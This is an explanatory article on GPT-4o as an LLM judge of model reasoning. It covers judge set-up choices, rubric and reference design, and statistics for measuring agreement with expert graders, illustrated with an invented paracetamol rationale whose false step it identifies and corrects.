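# GPT-4o as a judge of model reasoning, and where its scores differ from expert ratings of factual correctness

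## Why researchers ask GPT-4o to grade reasoning

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI released in May 2024. Researchers use it to grade other models' work by giving it a question, a model's response and scoring instructions. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge. Much of what LLM judges grade is step-by-step reasoning that physicians, physicists or other specialists would otherwise have to grade, so several groups have compared GPT-4o's scores with those of experts. Their results conflict, most of all over whether GPT-4o notices a false statement in a well-written explanation as reliably as an expert does.

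### Right answers from wrong steps

A model's rationale is the step-by-step explanation it gives for its answer. Grading a rationale takes effort. Checking only the final answer against an answer key is easier, but it can miss errors in the steps. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to find 15% of 80, multiplies 80 by 0.2, and reports 12. The answer is correct because two mistakes cancel out. The model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16, not 12.

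Much stronger models also reach correct answers despite errors in their reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 worked solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a reasoning error, or roughly one in six. A model can make an error and still answer correctly because it has memorised the answer, because it guesses luckily, or because the error's effect cancels out. Often it never uses the faulty step. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how the steps in models' reasoning depend on one another, found that most erroneous steps played no part in deriving the final answer. Errors are even easier to survive on multiple-choice questions, where a model can write down a molecule's structure incorrectly and still pick the right option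 because there are so few.

How often correct answers appear to rest on flawed reasoning depends on how strictly one counts. Yeadon and colleagues looked for the first false claim in each solution, whether or not anything depended on it. Advani reports that between 50% and 69% of the correct answers from three small models had flawed reasoning, but counted reasoning as flawed if its average step score was below 0.8, so one wrong step in four was enough. LLM judges, including GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, so the figure includes any errors they made.

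Reasoning steps matter in medicine because a model that names the right disease without considering the alternatives may get the next case wrong, and a clinician who relies on it would have no warning. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, built a set of 500 difficult medical questions with step-by-step rationales written by experts. In one response they examined, flawed reasoning led to a correct answer. In another, Llama-3.3-70B reached a wrong answer after partly correct reasoning. Grading against an answer key would mark the first response correct and give the second no credit for its sound steps.

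### Mechanism, logic and factual correctness

Graders who do read the steps can look for different things in them. Here is an invented rationale for the question "Can a large overdose of paracetamol damage the liver?" (paracetamol is the painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen):

> 1. The liver turns part of each dose of paracetamol into a toxic by-product.
> 2. The liver neutralises this by-product with glycogen, of which it holds a limited store.
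> 3. A large overdose uses up the store.
> 4. The by-product then builds up and kills liver cells. So yes, a large overdose can damage the liver.

The answer is correct and the explanation reads well, but step 2 is false because glutathione, not glycogen, neutralises the by-product. The liver stores sugar as glycogen.

The *mechanism* of a rationale is its causal account of how one thing brings about another. The paracetamol rationale says that a toxic by-product exhausts the cells' defence and the cells die, which is how the poisoning works. *Logic* concerns whether each step follows from the ones before it, whether or not the premises are true. Steps 3 and 4 would follow if glycogen did neutralise the by-product, so the logic is sound. *Factual correctness* concerns whether the individual claims are true, and step 2 is false because glutathione neutralises the by-product, not glycogen.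 Doctors treat paracetamol poisoning with acetylcysteine, which restores glutathione, but a reader who trusted step 2 might think that the patient needed sugar.

The categories can overlap. A strict toxicologist could also deduct points for mechanism, since the wrong substance is part of the causal chain. Whether they should depends on the rubric, the written criteria and score levels a grader applies. Two graders with different rubrics may give this rationale different marks even if they agree about everything in it.

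A rationale can also contain only true statements but draw a conclusion that does not follow from them, as in "The liver processes paracetamol, and liver cells can die, so a large overdose damages the liver." *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, an analysis of models' answers to medical exam questions, classifies such cases as "reasoning error despite factual accuracy". People make errors of logic as well. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 39 human-written steps that had failed a formal check of whether they followed from their premises, and traced 21 to human reasoning errors. The other failures came from faulty translation into formal logic or faulty annotation in the dataset.

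*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a real case similar to the paracetamol one. A small and a large Qwen model answered the same medical question with explanations of equal length, form and confidence, but they differed on one anatomical fact that decided the answer. The answer key would have caught that mistake, but it would not catch the one in the paracetamol rationale, which a grader can notice only by knowing some biochemistry or looking it up. Experts can miss such things too. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, expert raters at first disagreed about a model's explanation of a trauma report, then all marked it inaccurate after an audit exposed an omission that mattered for safety.

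### From expert graders to LLM judges

Reading rationales this closely is slow. Zhou and colleagues put the expert evaluation of their medical rationales at nearly 62 hours. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4o, evaluated them in about 52 minutes for 80 cents. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes a project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours annotating 13,290 statements from accounts of hospital stays. It also describes a GPT-4o judge of medical answers that cut about six hours of clinicians' work to some 35 minutes. Yeadon and colleagues' study was well staffed, but its physicists got through only 174 of the 237 solutions before resources ran out.

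Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Others had already tried it, but had not studied it systematically. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to choose between chatbot answers that people had already compared side by side. GPT-4 agreed with the human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) credits this work with establishing the method.

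The 80% figure, now cited well outside its original context, concerns which of two chat answers people preferred, and people can prefer a false answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cautions that the result does not establish a judge's reliability in every domain or under every rubric. Zheng and colleagues had themselves found a related weakness in how GPT-4 grades mathematics. GPT-4 judged ten questions twice each, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution, it failed in 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems it had misjudged when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was grading had misled it.

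Thousands of papers on LLM judges followed. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) identify four assumptions behind the enthusiasm for these judges: that they can stand in for human judgment, evaluate capably, scale, and are cheap. The savings in hours and dollars support only the last two. To learn whether the scores mean what an expert's would, researchers must have experts grade some of the same items.

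### GPT-4o's release, versions and withdrawal

GPT-4o's speed, price and rate limits at launch suited it to grading reasoning, and researchers who already used GPT-4 as a judge had little reason not to switch. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), it matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code at twice the speed and half the price, with rate limits (caps on how much a customer may send in a given time) five times as high. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* model page lists a price of $2.50 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At those prices, grading 500 rationales costs $2.25 if each rationale, with its question and instructions, takes 1,000 tokens and each verdict takes 200.

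"GPT-4o" refers to several models. OpenAI released three dated versions, called snapshots, through its API, the interface other software uses to access a model. Users can stay on one snapshot to keep the model's behaviour consistent. The name "gpt-4o" is an alias for the August 2024 snapshot, while "chatgpt-4o-latest" gave API users the GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat application. GPT-4o mini is a different model, and results do not carry over between it and GPT-4o.

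| Model | Access through | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 (3 April 2026 in Custom GPTs on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans) |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | API | 17 February 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | API | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | API | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | API | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 | API | 14 January 2027 |

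The ChatGPT dates come from OpenAI's January 2026 announcement and its help page on the retirement. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT once before, around the release of GPT-5, and brought it back after some paying users asked for more time. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. The API dates come from the August and November 2026 versions of OpenAI's list of retirements. The February 2026 API removal affected only chatgpt-4o-latest, so researchers could keep using the dated snapshots. In early December 2026, the August and November 2024 snapshots still accept requests and are due to shut down in about six weeks.

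After the shutdown, anyone who kept the original scores can still recompute an average or check a published agreement statistic. But they can't use the standard API to send the same rationales to the same judge and see whether the scores repeat, or to try a different rubric. OpenAI leaves open the possibility of dedicated capacity for some customers after a shutdown, which may help a few well-funded groups. Replacing GPT-4o with another model doesn't repeat the original evaluation. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that absolute scores may shift when the judge changes. Zhou and colleagues found that, for one set of rationales, the larger judges they tried gave average scores of 0.52 to 0.55, while three small Llama models gave 0.70 to 0.89. Follow-up is even harder when a paper reports only "GPT-4o" without naming the snapshot.

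GPT-4o is now far behind the strongest models. OpenAI recommends replacing it with gpt-6-luna, which is also its recommended replacement for GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest models of their generations. For production work, OpenAI's *Changelog* points developers to the GPT-6.2 family. A fault in GPT-4o's grading is therefore weak evidence about how a current model would grade. But papers from 2026 still use GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as judges, and many published scores depend on them.

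Researchers take three positions on what those scores are worth. Some hold that GPT-4o, with a suitable rubric, can stand in for expert graders, and they can cite Genovese and colleagues' conclusion that LLM judges match clinicians most closely on objective criteria, including factuality. Others hold that it gives high marks to text that sounds plausible, so its average score for factual correctness is higher than the experts' average for the same rationales. Still others hold that expert ratings are themselves an uncertain standard, as Chehbouni and colleagues argue of human judgments in general, so a gap between GPT-4o and the experts does not by itself show which of them is wrong.

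## How a GPT-4o judge is set up to score a rationale

To score rationales with GPT-4o, researchers collect the rationales, write instructions for the judge, decide what else to give it, and turn its replies into numbers. Two published set-ups illustrate most of these choices. *ToxReason* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models explain why a chemical harms the liver, heart or kidneys. Its judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which grades GPT-4o among other models, but the procedure would be the same with GPT-4o as the judge. *LlamaV-o1* (2025) presents a model that reasons about images, a benchmark of more than 1,000 questions, and the code for scoring reasoning steps on that benchmark.

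### Collecting the rationales

A model can write a different rationale each time it answers a question, so researchers have to decide which ones to grade. Park and colleagues ran each model on 193 chemicals at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable word. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead sampled 16 rationales per problem at temperature 0.7. They ranked these by the model's confidence, estimated from the probabilities of its words, and had GPT-4o-mini grade a sample of the most confident ones.

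The confidence cut-off for sampling rationales changed which model scored higher, even though the judge and the rubric stayed the same. When the sample came from the most confident half of the rationales, Phi-4-Reasoning scored 81.5 out of 100 and a small DeepSeek model scored 72.2. When it came from only the most confident tenth, Phi-4-Reasoning fell to 69.7 and the DeepSeek model rose to 79.9.

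Researchers should also remove any label that shows which model wrote a rationale. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ideas on 7-point scales. On average, the judges scored a set 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when it was labelled as their own selection than when it was labelled as another language model's, regardless of which model had chosen it. The study did not test GPT-4o or rationales, but labels are easy to leave out.

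Removing the label does not make a rationale fully anonymous, because the text still has its author's style. A simple classifier identified the model behind a set of story ideas 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, even though the ideas came from a fixed list and the sets contained none of the models' own wording.

### Writing the instructions

A judge prompt normally describes the task, the criteria and the scale. Here is a short one for the invented paracetamol rationale, in which step 2 wrongly credits glycogen, not glutathione, with neutralising the toxic by-product:

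> You are a toxicologist. Grade the explanation below, which answers the question "Can a large overdose of paracetamol damage the liver?"
>
> [The four steps of the rationale]
>
> Score each criterion from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Give your reason in one sentence before each score.
>
> - Mechanism: Does the explanation give the causal chain from the drug to the damage?
> - Logic: Does each step follow from the earlier ones, if you take those as true?
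> - Factual correctness: Is every claim true? Quote any false claim. Score 1 if the explanation depends on a false claim.

Published rubrics rarely separate these three so neatly. Park and colleagues use four criteria. Hallucination avoidance measures how well an explanation avoids unsupported or invented facts. Causal coherence measures whether the steps follow from one another in the right order, from the chemical's first effect to the damaged organ. Biological fidelity covers correct terminology, accurate relationships between events, and realistic physiology, so it mixes mechanism with factual correctness. The fourth criterion is overall quality. The paracetamol rationale could lose points for glycogen under hallucination avoidance, biological fidelity or both, and a reader could not tell why from the scores alone.

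A rubric can describe what the scores mean. *LlamaV-o1* has ten criteria, each scored from 1 to 10, with a description for every two points. Under "Hallucination", a 7 or 8 means one or two minor hallucinations. Park and colleagues tell their judge only that higher is better, and they give the scale as 0 to 10 in the paper but 1 to 10 in the prompt. Rubric wording can change scores considerably, which is a reason to publish the whole prompt.

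A judge can also give a true/false verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on medical and scientific answers, and measured accuracy as agreement with the majority vote of three larger models. GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two judges tested, was less accurate with ratings in all four settings. Across both judges, ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings. Because accuracy was measured against other models, the comparison does not show which format is closer to experts.

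Coarse scales lose information. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had GPT-4o score chat answers from 1 to 5 and separately choose between pairs of them. The scores and the choices conflicted in 27.95% of pairs. Wang and colleagues then used a 100-point scale and averaged over all the scores GPT-4o might have given, weighting each by its probability. If a judge gives 4 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, for example, the weighted score is 3.6, where the ordinary method would return 4. This reduced conflicts to 22.60%. I would expect some reduction from the counting alone, because

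 Wang and colleagues count two equal scores as a conflict whenever GPT-4o preferred one of the answers, and finer scores are less often equal.

### Choosing what else the judge sees

The paracetamol prompt uses reference-free judging, in which the prompt contains only the question and the response to be scored. GPT-4o would have to rely on its training to identify glycogen as the wrong substance. In reference-based judging, the prompt also contains a correct answer, an expert rationale or a source text. Adding the line "Reference: the liver neutralises the by-product with glutathione" would let the judge find the error by comparing the response with the reference.

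The reference has to cover the claim being checked. Pathak and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the correct final answer but no correct steps, which would not help with the glycogen error. *LlamaV-o1* uses a full chain of reference steps, on the grounds that a reference-free method can give a high score to reasoning that a small error has derailed. Its judge depends heavily on those steps because the published function sends it the question, reference steps and response as text, without the image. For a question about a chart, the judge can't independently check what the chart shows.

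References can also favour some models. GPT-4o drafted the reference steps for this benchmark, and human verifiers then corrected over 25% of the data. GPT-4o got the highest score for reasoning steps, 76.68, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Gemini models had more correct final answers. Its rationales may have been better, but they may also have scored higher because they resembled the reference steps it had drafted.

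ToxReason uses an adverse outcome pathway as the reference. This is a causal chain that toxicologists have documented from a chemical's first interaction in the body to the resulting harm. In one such pathway, a chemical activates the glucocorticoid receptor, liver cells burn less fat, triglycerides accumulate, and the liver becomes fatty. A small Qwen model generated an explanation of the same case based on lipid accumulation, oxidative stress, inflammation and cell death. The judge gave it 4 for hallucination avoidance, 5 for causal coherence, 5 for biological fidelity and 4 overall. The judge's stated reasons for marking it down were that it left out steps and that oxidative stress, inflammation and cell death were not in the reference pathway. All three occur in fatty liver disease, so at least part of the penalty was for departing from the reference, whether or not the claims were false.

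A model that Park and colleagues had trained on such pathways followed the reference almost step for step and received 8, 9, 8 and 8. But the reference is doubtful. The chemical is mifepristone, which doctors use to *block* the glucocorticoid receptor in Cushing's syndrome, although it can weakly activate the receptor in some laboratory tests. The judge could not have detected this problem because its prompt has places for the correct pathway, the correct toxicities and the model's response, but none for the chemical.

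### Grading the whole rationale or each step

Both set-ups give the judge the whole rationale and ask for scores that apply to all of it. Others use GPT-4o to check individual steps. In *VCR-Bench* (2025), a test of reasoning about videos, GPT-4o first decides whether each reference step appears in the rationale. The share that does is the recall. It then decides whether each step of the rationale is accurate, and the share that is gives the precision. The two combine into a single score:

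F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*MME-CoT* (2025) uses GPT-4o to calculate recall and precision in a similar way for reasoning about images.

Suppose the reference for the paracetamol question has the same four steps as the rationale, except that step 2 names glutathione instead of glycogen. Three of the reference steps appear in the rationale and three of the rationale's steps are accurate, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. A stricter judge might also reject step 3, "A large overdose uses up the store", because the store it refers to is glycogen. All three figures would then be 0.5. In both cases, the step-by-step verdicts show which step has the first error, which a score for the whole rationale does not.

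*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) has GPT-4o compare the response with a correct step-by-step answer and, if the response is wrong, identify the first step that failed. This avoids penalising a model repeatedly for the consequences of one mistake, but it misses any independent mistakes later on.

Park and colleagues supplement their judge with a score from a sequence-alignment algorithm. A small language model turns each step of the explanation and of the reference pathway into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a program can calculate how similar any two steps are. The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists developed to compare proteins, then finds the best way to line up the two sequences without changing their order. A matched pair adds its similarity to the total, and a step without a partner subtracts 0.3. The program rescales the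 total to between 0 and 1:

alignment score = (total − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The maximum is the number of steps in the shorter sequence, and the minimum is the total if every step were unpaired.

This works for order and missing steps, but much less well for a single wrong word. Suppose three steps of the paracetamol rationale each have a similarity of 0.9 to their reference steps, and the glycogen step has 0.8 because most of its wording is still right. The total is 3.5, and with a maximum of 4 and a minimum of −2.4, the score is 0.92. If replacing glycogen with glutathione raised the fourth similarity to 0.9, the score would rise only to 0.94.

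The judge's overall scores in ToxReason had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the alignment scores (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was lowest for biological fidelity, at 0.69. These results are reasonable evidence that the judge gives higher scores to explanations that follow the pathway, but weaker evidence that it detects false facts, since the alignment algorithm is bad at detecting them too.

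### Fixing the output format and temperature

A program has to extract the scores from the judge's reply. *LlamaV-o1* therefore supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields the reply must contain. Its prompt also includes a warning that any change of format will crash the whole system. *GIM* (2026) also uses a schema and retries a failed call up to three times.

Researchers also need a rule for replies that don't follow the required format. *RLearner-LLM* (2026), which uses GPT-4o-mini to choose the better of two explanations, counts any malformed reply as a tie. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of 12 models grading student essays, Sunkavalli (2026) changed scores that were not on the scale to the nearest permitted value and kept the originals. Unless researchers keep the original replies, a reader can't tell whether a tie means that the judge found two explanations equally good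 or that the program couldn't read its reply.

A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the score, as in ToxReason, cannot have influenced that score. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) found that one version of GPT-4 gave dialogues a mean score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first.

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge is more accurate when it gives its reasons before its verdict. Of the three formats that Zhang and colleagues tried, a verdict followed by a critique was the most accurate in five of eight settings. Judges using this format passed more good answers than judges that wrote the critique first, but they also passed more bad ones. This could make the format a poor choice for a researcher who is mainly worried about false facts.

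Researchers usually set the judge's temperature to 0 to make its scores repeatable. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) does this with GPT-4o and sends each piece of feedback in a separate call so that one can't affect another's score. Some verdicts still change at temperature 0. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran GPT-4o and other judges five times at that setting and found at least 95.54% agreement between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reversed about 14% of its choices between two answers at temperature 1.

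### Reporting which model did the judging

The main text of *LlamaV-o1* names GPT-4o as the judge of reasoning steps, and the appendix prints the scoring function under the heading "gpt-4o as a judge". But the function calls "gpt-4o-mini", with temperature 0 and a limit of 500 tokens, and the paragraph introducing the code also names GPT-4o-mini. If this code produced the published scores, they came from GPT-4o-mini and are not evidence about GPT-4o.

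The two models can differ noticeably as judges. When Pathak and colleagues compared them on a 5-point scale, the models' scores were within one point of each other 82% of the time and differed by at least two points in the other 18% of cases.

Even "gpt-4o-mini" is incomplete, because it does not identify a dated version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same companies, none of them OpenAI's, and found that the average essay score shifted by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. *RLearner-LLM* is a better example of reporting because it gives the snapshot (gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18), the prompt, the temperature, the token limit and the rule for malformed replies.

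### Combining the scores

If a researcher asks GPT-4o for a single score for the paracetamol rationale, it might give 4 out of 5 because the conclusion is right, the steps are in order and the explanation is clear. That score would not reveal the false fact. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o might give 4 for mechanism, 5 for logic and 1 for factual correctness, and quote the sentence about glycogen. But it might also miss the error and give 5 for factual correctness, in which case the separate scores would not reveal the false fact either.

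They also work only if the judge doesn't let its score on one criterion affect the others. Human graders who like an essay tend to score it higher on every criterion, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli found that scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved a measure of this effect in six cheaper LLM judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) scores criteria separately for the same reason. Making three calls of the same length per rationale would raise the cost of grading the 500 rationales from $2.25 to $6.75 at GPT-4o's listed prices.

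Averaging scores across criteria can hide a false fact. Pathak and colleagues score faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality from 1 to 5, rescale each score to run from 0 to 1, and take the mean. A rationale that scores 1 for factuality and 5 on the other three criteria gets 0.75, the same as one that scores 4 on all four. In their results, faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98 but with factuality at only 0.35 to 0.61, so the average counts roughly the same quality three times and factuality once. Their "factuality" is also narrower than factual correctness, since it concerns whether a rationale stays grounded in the problem it was given.

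The ten-criterion average in *LlamaV-o1* has a similar weakness. One sample result in the prompt has the lowest possible score on eight criteria but 9 for avoiding repetition and 9 for avoiding redundancy, which raises the overall score to 2.6. The judge also has to calculate the average itself, and the prompt's other sample lists an average of 8.65 when the correct figure is 8.45. Calculating the average in code would be safer.

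The overall score in ToxReason is a separate judgment, not an average of the other three scores. Park and colleagues report that GPT-5's explanations received 5.6 for hallucination avoidance, 5.8 for causal coherence and 6.2 for biological fidelity, but 5.4 overall, lower than any of the three.

Finally, researchers can run the judge several times and average the results. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 items per task. The remaining uncertainty was small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. The benefit of repetition can depend on the criterion. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were consistent from run to run when rating the coherence of summaries, but very inconsistent when rating fluency.

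Repeated scoring reduces random variation, but Sunkavalli found that it did not make essay scores more accurate, because each judge was consistently too harsh or too lenient. If GPT-4o accepts glycogen on every run, averaging ten runs will not lower the score for factual correctness.

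## How agreement between a judge and experts is measured

Repeated runs can't reveal an error that GPT-4o makes every time, so most studies that test an LLM judge have experts grade a sample of the items and compare the two sets of scores. The measured agreement depends on how the researchers collect the experts' scores and which statistic they report. In a later example, the same ten scores give an agreement of 0.97 on one common statistic and 0.05 on another.

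### Collecting the experts' scores

In *Tiny Moves*, Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to judge models' descriptions of biological pathways, which are chains of reactions such as those that carry proteins into a cell's mitochondria. Their test of the judge was small but followed good practice. Two biologists did the same task using the exact prompt GPT-4o had received, without seeing each other's labels or GPT-4o's.

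Experts rate without seeing the judge's scores, because their ratings may drift towards scores they have seen. The expert and the judge use the same rubric, because different rubrics can make them seem to disagree when they don't. A second expert's ratings provide a standard of comparison. Agreement of 0.6 between the judge and an expert is poor if the two experts agree with each other at 0.9, but about as good as one could hope for if the experts also agree at only 0.6.

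In the first of two tasks, a model had tried to repair a pathway containing a planted error, and GPT-4o and two biologists judged whether the error was still there. Dobrowolska and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On 20 items, alpha was 1.00 between GPT-4o and one biologist and 0.90 between GPT-4o and the other, which corresponds to one disagreement. Alpha between the two biologists was also 0.90.

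The second task was harder. The graders had to decide whether a model's text correctly described a given reaction from Reactome, a database of pathways. They checked 27 reactions on four criteria:

| Criterion | Biologist 1 and biologist 2 | GPT-4o and biologist 1 | GPT-4o and biologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input molecules | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Output molecules | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Direction of the reaction | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
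| Type of reaction | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

GPT-4o came close to the biologists on the type of reaction but fell far short on the input molecules, a difference that an average over the four criteria would have hidden. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and found that the biologists were stricter about short-lived protein complexes, while GPT-4o was stricter when a text named one protein and Reactome named the whole family. The low figures therefore don't show that GPT-4o was too lenient.

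Samples this small leave a lot of uncertainty. Even with 20 matches out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 83% to 100%. For alpha and similar statistics, researchers usually get an interval by bootstrapping. They randomly draw a new sample of the same size from the original items, allowing repeats, and recalculate the statistic. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. If several items come from the same source, researchers should draw whole sources rather than individual items. The 27 reactions came from only five pathways, so they provide less information than 27 unrelated items would.

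A pilot round helps researchers find problems in the rubric before the final comparison. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 340 law exams set at the University of Zurich. Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote a grading prompt, tried it with GPT-4o on answers from a range of courses, and revised it until they were satisfied. A key difficulty was deciding how heavily to penalise errors. Pilot items should not appear in the final comparison, because a prompt tuned on them will look better than it is.

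### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items to which two graders give the same score. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, report it for a GPT-4o judge of answers about Korean fire-safety law. The judge compared each answer with the National Fire Agency's official reply and returned 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Human raters then graded answers that GPT-4o itself had written:

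| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the humans agreed on 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3% of answers. But two graders who often say "correct" will agree fairly often by luck. If GPT-4o and the humans had kept their totals but handed out their verdicts at random, both would have said "correct" for 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of answers and "incorrect" for 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6%, which makes 55.3% in all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

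kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74, which means GPT-4o got about 74% of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the humans 72.0% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

The human raters were two of the paper's authors, who had no specialised legal training, and their kappa with each other was 0.88. The task was feasible because they had the official reply and the relevant law in front of them. The 0.74 therefore measures GPT-4o's agreement with careful readers checking an answer against a reference, not with fire-safety lawyers.

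Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. A false acceptance occurs when a judge passes a response that the experts consider wrong. GPT-4o passed only 0.9 of the 28.0 percentage points that the humans marked incorrect, a false acceptance rate of about 3%. It rejected 10.8 of the 72.0 points that they marked correct, or 15%, so it was stricter than they were. Chae, Yeom and colleagues found that this happened mostly when the official reply was short and the answer gave more detail. If the 0.9 and 10.8 points were swapped and the cases of agreement stayed the same, kappa would still be 0.74, but the judge would be passing 28% of the wrong answers. Determining whether GPT-4o overrates factual correctness therefore requires both error rates as well as kappa.

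Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared percent agreement with kappa for 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chat answers, GPT-4o chose the same answer as the humans 83.2% of the time but had a kappa of 0.45. Percent agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 points for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement seriously overstates how well judges discriminate, and recommend using kappa or alpha as the main figure.

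The recommendation is sound, but chance can't explain the whole gap between 83.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.45 on MT-Bench. With three possible verdicts (the first answer, the second, or a tie), Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third. At that rate, 83.2% agreement would give a kappa of 0.75, and a kappa of 0.45 would need only about 63% agreement. The rest of the gap probably arises because the percentage leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

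On JudgeBench, which has 350 items with objectively correct answers, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 66.7% of the time. Guessing would agree about half the time, so its kappa was only 0.31, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. GPT-4o ranked 8th of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, but 18th on JudgeBench. A good score for predicting which answer people prefer is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell which answer is correct.

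### Statistics for scales with several levels

On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa takes the size of the difference into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, the disagreement on an item is the difference between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it is the square of the difference, so one four-point difference counts as much as 16 one-point differences. Researchers calculate the disagreement expected by chance by pairing every score from one grader with every score from the other and averaging the disagreement across all pairs.

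Krippendorff's alpha has the same form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha calculates expected disagreement by pooling all the graders' scores and drawing pairs from the pool. It works with more than two graders and with missing scores. Researchers can measure disagreement as same or different (nominal), by the order of the levels (ordinal), or by the numerical difference (interval). The choice can change the result, so a paper should state which one it used.

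The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from the reasons why scores vary. Some rationales are better than others, some graders are more generous than others, and some variation remains after allowing for both. Two versions are common:

ICC for absolute agreement = V(rationales) / (V(rationales) + V(graders) + V(remainder))

ICC for consistency = V(rationales) / (V(rationales) + V(remainder))

V stands for variance. The consistency version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) ignores differences between raters' average scores, so a judge that scores every answer exactly one point higher than the experts would still get a perfect 1. If a paper reports "the ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether such differences lowered the judge's result.

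### Ordering and level

Suppose that an expert gives five rationales 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 for factual correctness, and a judge gives the same rationales 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge puts them in almost the same order as the expert, but never gives the same score. Its mean is 4.2 and the expert's is 2.4, so it over-rates them by 1.8 points. Here is what the different statistics make of these scores:

| Statistic | Result |
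|---|---|
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.97 |
| ICC for consistency | 0.90 |
| ICC for absolute agreement | 0.35 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.30 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.05 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.14 |
| Exact agreement | 0% |

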